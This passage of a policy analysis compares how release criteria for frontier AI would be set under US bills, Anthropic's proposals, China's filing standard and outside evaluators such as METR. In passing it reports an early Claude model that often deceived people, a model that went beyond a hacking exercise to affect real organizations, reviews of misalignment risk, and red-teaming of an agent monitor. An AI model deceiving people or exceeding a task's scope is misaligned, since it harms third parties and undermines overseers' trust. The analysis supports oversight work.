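| Who can block | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
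| How the criterion changes | The company revises its own; the regulator revises the evaluation system | The regulator revises its conditions | The government revises its standards and can add limits on the pace of development |

Under FRONTIER, officials could block a model, but no binding standard would specify in advance what a company had to achieve. This is the largest gap between the power to block and the criterion for using it, so much would depend on how carefully officials explained their decisions.

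MONITOR changes what happens when officials do nothing. Suppose the regulator has the staff to examine ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. If every release needs approval, five models must wait, and some are probably safe. If a release can go ahead unless officials block it, five models reach the public without a proper check. The first system produces more false stops and the second more false passes. A licensing law therefore needs a well-staffed regulator, or companies will soon persuade Congress that the delays are intolerable.

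Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators would test them before both internal use and release, which would close the gap that lawyers are arguing about in Europe. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

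It could also require companies to "specify" and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This wording suggests that a company might propose its own limit even under the strictest bill. That isn't necessarily a weakness if the government can reject the proposal, as the FDA can reject a drug company's proposed endpoint.

The main drawback of the SAFE AI Act is its schedule. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For more than a year, the Secretary could block a model before the government had written the standards that models are supposed to meet. Even a rough interim standard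 would make those orders easier to justify and to challenge.

All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, which is a recent change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, that would have overridden state laws for three years. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on another senator's plan, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

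The objection is fair when states require different tests for the same danger, because a company would have to repeat its work without making anyone safer. It is weaker when a state uses the federal test but requires a better result. Congress could standardize the test and still let states set a stricter pass mark, as Anterola and colleagues propose for companies.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a political scientist quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Maloy is the bills' only Republican sponsor.

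### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law of its own design since June 2026. Its position has changed considerably since then, which makes its interests easier to see.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the June framework, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research that could make those risks worse. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. The government could "block or deter" a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with repeated violations. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

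Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares such a veto to the regulation of aircraft. A model that failed to meet high standards would be kept off the market or withdrawn from it. Either a government agency or private organizations authorized by the government could do the testing. The aviation regulator has a numerical limit, but the AI framework refers only to "unacceptable risks" and leaves the term to be defined later.

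In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

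As in California, the bill's numbers measure how severe the harm would be, not how likely it is. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, twice the figure in the bill, but a judge might well decide that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk. The Commerce Department could not block a model itself and would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators.

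Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft bill would arguably have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The court had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer and its users, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they judged could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Critics expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits, as issuers had encouraged credit rating agencies to do. The department could never have set standards for evaluators or models, and many state laws on frontier AI would have lost their force, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

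Hashim himself prefers the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated research to those in the version of FRONTIER then before Congress. Anthropic had lost its newest product to an unexplained order, so it understandably wanted a judge to examine the next order. But the draft gave the company much stronger protection against a regulator's mistakes than it gave the public against the company's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part about state laws.

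Amodei then set out five principles for legislation on November 30, which Stanton summarizes:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations that they license, test the models. The government can block releases, internal use and even training if the risk is unacceptable.
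3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This is much tougher than the October draft. Licensed evaluators replace self-certified ones, and the power to block extends to training. Decisions would follow "a well-defined administrative process", with no mention of having to win a court case first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and as opposing any reduction in companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both. But the principles still contain no pass mark, so someone else would have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk or too fast a pace.

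The fourth principle comes closest to setting a fixed number. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is voluntarily adopting 14. In a year with three such models, a 90-day wait would keep a company from using its best model for research for up to 270 days, compared with 42 days under a 14-day wait. Few companies would accept the longer wait unless their competitors had to accept it too, which explains the difference between the two figures.

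Anthropic therefore has an honest reason to want binding rules, but they would also serve its business. A limit on the pace of development would help a company already near the front, because rivals would find it harder to overtake. Compulsory safeguards cost less for a company that has already built them. The size limits in the June framework are some evidence against a self-serving motive, since they would exempt small competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company.

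Amodei argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single careless company could put the public at risk. That is true even if the proposal benefits its author. Legislators should be more careful with the details of the trigger and the procedure for blocking a model, because the October draft consistently favored the developer on both.

### Would a regulator write better criteria?

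A regulator has two advantages that no company can match. An elected legislature can give it authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, and it can apply one limit to every rival. Suppose the public will tolerate a 1% chance each year that any AI developer causes a catastrophe, and five developers pose equal and independent risks. The limit for each one is

1 − 0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.2%

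If each company instead chose 1% as its own limit, the total chance would be

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Every company could claim to meet a 1% standard while the public faced almost five times the risk it had accepted. A regulator could divide the 1% among the companies. A common limit would also remove a company's excuse for loosening its criteria to match a domestic rival, though the company could still cite competition from China. To address that, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter chip export controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors.

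Regulators still know less than developers about what models can do, which is a serious objection to letting them set pass criteria. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. But this lack of expertise matters more for choosing tests than for setting a risk limit. A regulator could set the limit itself, require companies to propose the tests, and reject any it found unconvincing.

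Slow revision may be the harder problem. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. At that rate, it would publish about four more before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. Fixed numbers also go out of date. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations this year will need fewer than 7 × 10²⁴ next year. It will then fall below the 10²⁵ line in Anthropic's framework, although it is just as dangerous. To address this, the EU Act lets the Commission change its figure without a new law.

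If officials can update a criterion quickly, they can also loosen it quickly. Under Anthropic's October draft, only Congress could change the standard. That would have protected it from a hasty administration but left the country with a test written before anyone had seen the models it applied to. A safer arrangement would let the regulator tighten a criterion at once but require notice, published reasons and a delay before loosening one. Companies would rightly object that a criterion can be too strict as well as too lenient, so a tightened one should expire unless the regulator justifies it within a fixed time.

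Political pressure can lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model because the administration wants rapid growth, or to block a safe one because the administration is quarreling with its developer. The June directive does not prove such a motive, but because it gave no reasons, nobody could rule one out. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which handled that case, and SAFE would give the power to block to a Secretary whom the president can fire at will. Industry also has years to influence any agency, and the FDA's dealings with Biogen show how a regulator can grow too close to a company without corruption.

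Court review would help guard against favoritism and grudges, but a full trial before every order could take too long in an emergency. A law could let officials halt a model immediately for a short period, such as 30 days. To extend the halt, they would have to show a judge that the model failed a criterion published before they tested it. Under such a law, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on June 12, but by mid-July the government would have had to identify the criterion it failed or let the order expire.

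## China's generative AI filing: pass rates written by the state

China already publishes numerical pass marks for AI services. A public chatbot needs clearance from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and a national standard lists the scores it should reach. Unlike the two marks that xAI wrote and later dropped, China's apply to every company. They mostly concern what a chatbot may say, especially about politics.

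### Which services must file

The duty to file comes from interim measures on generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as Bit Wise translates it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the article generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

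An app that calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter process called registration with the local office. The rules cover services for the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. The checkpoint therefore comes at least as late as those in most company frameworks.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, sets out the filing steps. A company gets a form from the regulator's provincial office, tests its own service, and submits a safety report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. It also provides some test accounts with its extra content filters on and some with them off, so officials can see how much of the good behavior comes from the model itself.

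Provincial officials check the documents and run their own tests. If the service fails, the company changes the model or the paperwork based on their feedback and tries again. If it passes, the national office also reviews it, then either issues a filing number or makes the company file again.

The Cyberspace Administration oversees TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, according to Morrison Foerster. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) allows a company to hire an outside agency for the first assessment, but industry insiders told Bit Wise for *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that practically every company tested itself. The officials' tests are therefore the only independent measurement most services get, and the regulator does not publish what they contain. Some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced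 these tests to agencies the lawyers could not name.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as mere registration, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise found evidence for Sheehan's view, including cases that went through several rounds of retraining. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply. A false stop would then be a long delay. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't count the services that are stuck.

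### The numbers

The 2024 document contained the first pass marks. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Both use the same list of 31 risks, in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An output is acceptable if it contains none of these risks.

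| | 2024 document | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Same, covering every language and type of output |
| Acceptable outputs | At least 90% of 1,000 sampled, in each of three checks: by people, by keywords and by a classifier | At least 90% of 1,000 sampled, in a check by people and an automated one |
| Forbidden questions | Refuse at least 95% of 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Same |
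| Permitted questions | Refuse at most 5% of 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Same |
| Training data | At least 96% acceptable in a check of 4,000 items by people, and 98% in an automated check of a tenth of the data | Same |

The 2025 standard leaves the levels almost unchanged but alters their legal form. The 90% rate is in the main text, while the refusal rates and sample sizes are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard is a recommendation, not binding law, but in practice a company that ignores it still has to satisfy officials who use it.

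Under the 2024 document, a company that missed a requirement could explain why and describe its plan to comply, and its report would conclude that the service partially met the requirements. The appendix to the 2025 standard is stricter, and one missed pass mark makes the service non-compliant on that part of the assessment. Companies also once had to act against users who entered improper content three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending them. That rule is now looser, because companies choose the number themselves.

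The core of the criterion predates the 2024 document. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes a draft from October 2023 that already included the 31 risks and a ban on any training data source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content. The 2025 standard keeps both, whereas Anthropic rewrote its thresholds several times over the same two years.

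However, Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often want higher scores than the published minimums. NetEase advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. A *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000. If officials can privately raise a published minimum, they can also raise it for one company and not another, or after seeing a model's results.

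### Does this service pass?

Suppose a company tests an invented chatbot, finds a problem, retrains the model and tests it again.

| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs, checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 931 | 926 |
| Acceptable outputs, automated check | At least 900 of 1,000 | 944 | 940 |
| Forbidden questions refused | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | 282 |
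| Permitted questions refused | At most 15 of 300 | 18 | 12 |

On the first attempt, 93.1% of the outputs are acceptable by the stricter of the two checks, comfortably above 90%. The service still fails because it refuses 6% of the permitted questions. The company makes the model less cautious, but the service fails again because it now refuses only 94% of the forbidden questions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on forbidden questions and the worst possible score on permitted ones. The limit on excessive caution is one of the better features of the Chinese standard, and few other AI safety criteria have one.

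The main pass mark has two weaknesses. One is that the company draws the sample. Imagine a bank of 2,000 questions on which the model gives 1,780 acceptable answers, or 89%, just short of the mark. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 9% chance of reaching 900 anyway. If the company draws five samples and reports the best, the chance of a false pass is

1 − 0.913⁵ ≈ 37%

The standard does not limit how many samples a company may draw, so only the officials' own tests guard against this.

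The other weakness is that good results on one risk can make up for very bad results on another. The bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, so a model that gave an unacceptable answer to all 50 would lose 2.5 percentage points, and it can lose 10 and still pass. The refusal test might not catch it either, because that bank needs only 20 questions on each risk, which is 4% of 500, and the model is allowed to answer 5% of the forbidden questions. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would solve this.

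### Who wrote the standard

The state issued the standard, but companies helped write it. The 2025 text lists 41 drafting organizations, more than half of them companies. These include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as NetEase, which sells help with passing. The other drafters include universities, government research centers and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

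The companies knew things that officials needed to know, such as how to sample training data and what a classifier can detect. Their involvement also created a risk that they would choose levels their own models could already reach. Some evidence suggests this didn't happen. According to Bit Wise, Alibaba publicly argued in April 2024 for lighter controls on training data, with more of the restrictions on outputs instead. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both documents, but the 2025 standard kept every numerical limit on training data.

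Joint drafting is also less dangerous when one criterion covers a whole industry. In the aducanumab case, Biogen and the FDA were discussing a single drug whose results they had both seen. Chinese companies were writing a rule that would also bind their competitors and would apply to models they had not yet built. They might all prefer a lenient rule, but none could easily write it to fit one disappointing result.

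### How many services have passed

Companies had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total a year later at 748. By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

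A compulsory checkpoint with numerical pass marks has therefore not stopped Chinese companies from releasing many products. The totals do not show whether the checkpoint is strict, because nobody outside the government knows how many services applied or how much each one had to change. The totals also count services, not companies, and one company may file several.

After filing, a company must reassess its service in-house whenever it makes an important update, but Bit Wise points out that the standard leaves unclear which updates count as important. Companies that update their models every few weeks could end up with models very different from the versions officials tested.

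### Training to the test

Companies can train their chatbots to meet a pass mark that they know in advance. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a small industry of agencies was preparing chatbots for the government's test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarizes the report.

Coaching is harmless if it makes the model behave better in general, but not if the model only learns the answers to familiar questions. The 2025 standard makes such narrow learning more likely because it suggests that companies use a bank of safety questions to improve the model and then retest it, but doesn't require them to set aside fresh questions for the assessment. Monthly updates to the question banks help a little, but the company also writes the new questions.

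The tests are also simple. Bit Wise explains that testers ask a question and grade the answer, and are not required to trick the model or argue with it, as a determined user would. Companies must also monitor what users type and watch for attacks, which partly makes up for this. The officials' unpublished tests are harder to train for, which is an argument for some secrecy. But a regulator could get the same benefit by publishing the required score and keeping only the questions secret.

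### Political content comes first

The test concentrates on what the Chinese government most wants to control. The questions that models must refuse need to cover only two of the five groups of risk, core values and discrimination. The core values group begins with subverting state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, though it also includes pornography and the promotion of violence. According to the 2024 *Journal* report, about half of the questions that models had to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

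China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions written with help from an organization involved in the drafting. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity". The researchers then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, one of those two replied that there was no such process. The test was small, but it illustrates how a false answer can pass where a true one would fail.

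A company has to build a chatbot that can discuss politics acceptably. The permitted questions must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses too many permitted questions fails.

The Cyberspace Administration does not profit from a release, which is why regulators are expected to write better criteria than companies. But it has an interest in protecting the ruling party, and it has written that interest into the pass criteria. The same procedure would work just as well with a criterion that served the public better, but a clear threshold and an independent test cannot correct for a criterion that measures the wrong thing.

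### Catastrophic risk

Neither document has a test for catastrophic risk. The 2024 text required companies to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It called for caution about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise noticed that the May 2024 draft of the national standard omitted this passage, and the final version has nothing in its place.

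Officials could still object to a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent, since the 31 risks include endangering national security and people's health. But in the main test, that explanation would count as just one of the 100 unacceptable answers allowed. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for insults or copyright violations, where one bad answer does limited damage, but it is far too low when one answer could help someone kill thousands of people.

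The main change in 2026 was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on September 14. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people might be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its progress. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies.

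The filing system now also covers new kinds of product. The latest approvals include three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. The government issued separate measures for services that imitate human interaction this year (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

Officials acknowledge that the testing has gaps. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center called for regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. A researcher at a state institute described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the center and the institute among the framework's drafters, so these ideas may well reach the filing process.

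Chinese regulators already have early access to each public model and the power to hold it back, which American officials would gain only under the bills in Congress. The Chinese regulators could start testing for dangerous capabilities without a new law. Provincial offices might not wait for a new standard either, since they already demand more than the current one requires. Companies would then have to meet an unpublished criterion for catastrophic risk.

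## Outside evaluators of AI companies: what they may check and decide

A Chinese company can't launch a public chatbot until officials have tested it. In the United States and Britain, outside evaluators examine frontier models mostly because the developer has agreed to let them, and none of the best-known evaluators can stop a release.

### Four kinds of work

Outside evaluators may test a model, review the company's argument that the model is safe enough, or audit whether the company followed its own policy. A few want to write the criterion the model must meet.

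| Organization | Status | Main work | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Tests models and reviews companies' risk reports | No |
| Apollo Research | Private research group | Tests models for deception | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public body | Tests models and their safeguards | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Public body, part of NIST | Tests models and publishes guidance | No |

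The two public bodies belong to governments but are not regulators, because they have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. The US government has other powers, including export controls, which a different office administers. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 relied on those controls.

A test can be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR had to rely on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion may well have been right, but it depended partly on what Anthropic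 chose to share.

Testers can still influence a company that is free to ignore them. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, but Anthropic itself judged whether the problem was fixed.

Testers also need someone to check their precautions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but has since changed. The institute published its own report on the incident in August.

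Compliance audits are rarer. Anthropic commissions a check of its procedures about once a year, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. METR has in the past avoided calling its work auditing.

### METR's review of October 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic based this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

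METR gave its opinion of the argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This difference matters because an argument from limited ability gets weaker with each new model.

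Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A short calculation shows how much this second criticism matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company never raises a false alarm. If its methods detect a high risk 90% of the time, a finding of "low" cuts the chance to about 1%. If they detect it only 30% of the time, the chance is still

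0.07 / 0.97 ≈ 7%

The company would publish the same reassuring sentence in both cases, so only someone who had examined the methods could tell readers how much to rely on it.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. The reviewers saw these examples and thought less of the company's safeguards than they would have from the public evidence alone, so outsiders who read only the public version were likely to be too confident in them.

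Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. The company deserves credit for letting a critical review appear in full. But as long as it holds a veto, the public can't know whether a harsher review exists. Anthropic had announced better terms for future reviews five days earlier. Its policy did not require it to change its own finding, or to hold back a model, because a reviewer found the argument weak.

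In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its opinion on the part of Anthropic's February report that argued that the risk from automated research was very low. The second version took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Even with those changes, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Publishing both versions was good practice, because a company that sees criticism in advance can improve its wording without improving its evidence, and readers can check for this only if they also have the first opinion.

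### When Anthropic must accept a review

The October review was voluntary. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report leaves out too much.

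Outside review should become more regular because Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold. Its plans for a company at that stage include review by at least one "disinterested" outside party, whether or not the report is heavily redacted. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

Under the policy, reviewers should know how tests of AI models can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. The reviewing organization, the individuals who do the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. This condition is weak, since a firm that earned 90% of its income from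 AI developers could meet it. The minimum conditions also include nothing about people who recently worked at Anthropic or hope to work there soon.

Reviewers receive the full report, except for anything that Anthropic has a legal reason to remove. They must publish their view of the report's reasoning and say whether the public redactions are justified and whether any affect a disagreement. METR (2026) had already done something similar in its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, where it assessed five redactions individually. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticize the company freely.

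Timing limits what a review can do. The chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the trust. Reviewers may receive it a week later and then have 30 days to comment, so their opinion can arrive more than five weeks after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

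### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the kind of embedded evaluators that the White House accord later encouraged across the industry. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished products.

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such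 as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic does not pay METR for this. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units of text companies use to measure use of their models.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture announced a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to its clients, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic that METR lacks. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to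 defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows what outside evaluators can do with deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

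No outsider could have produced that estimate from published information, but even with this access METR could not determine whether Anthropic had met its threshold, which requires a doubling. The main analysis, based on the company's own index of capabilities, gave a factor of 1.9, and other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Whoever chooses the analysis therefore largely determines whether the result reaches the threshold. Anthropic made that choice five days later, when it declared the threshold met.

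Readers could check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company told METR were meant to remove information that could help competitors. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in its October announcement. The work began two months before the announcement, so it may have been done under older terms. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see from the table how much was missing, but they still had to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

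### How far the comparison with banks holds

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) responds that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority except what Anthropic can take away. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

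Gyges is right about authority, but the history of bank supervision suggests that authority might not be enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its own supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw, despite having legal powers and public salaries. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff and depends on their goodwill for information faces at least as much pressure to be agreeable.

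An embedded evaluator can be useful without a veto, as the Pentagon's test office was with the Sergeant York gun. Anthropic could end METR's access, but doing so after an unfavorable report would be hard to explain to customers, employees and Congress. That difficulty protects METR more when its findings are public than when the company has redacted them.

### Private bodies that write the rules

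So far, these evaluators have worked with criteria that the developer wrote. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that private bodies should write many of the detailed rules. Under their plan, called regulatory markets, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It then licenses private regulators, which each develop their own rules and tests for achieving it. Every developer must buy the services of one of these regulators. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the license of any that fails.

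Competition gives private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, and they can pay experts more than a government can. The public authority still decides how much risk is acceptable.

The plan works best when bad outcomes are common enough to count. A government can tell within a year or two whether one regulator's self-driving cars crash more often than another's. Now suppose the limit for AI is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per developer per year, and a careless regulator allows 1%. If it oversees five developers for ten years, the chance that nothing goes wrong is

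0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A regulator that allowed ten times the permitted risk would therefore probably still have a perfect record. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods rather than its record, which requires much of the expertise the government had hoped to leave to the market.

Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. In Europe, medical device manufacturers already pick and pay one of many approved private bodies to review their products. In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* found some of these bodies willing to approve a fictitious hip implant whose design resembled that of a recalled one. Under rules adopted in 2017, a manufacturer has to tell a new body about earlier refusals. Applying the same rule to AI developers would take little effort.

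Independent verification organizations are a more recent version of the idea, and how much power they would have depends on the bill. The first version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court. That protection would be a strong incentive to seek certification, but it would hurt victims if the certifier was lenient. In the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress, verification organizations mainly measure, and somebody else writes the criterion.

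Standards bodies are a slower alternative. Committees of experts, many of them employed by the companies concerned, negotiate a text until most members can accept it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. But the European bodies missed their 2025 target for the first AI standards. The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages AI but doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a certified company can still choose its own thresholds.

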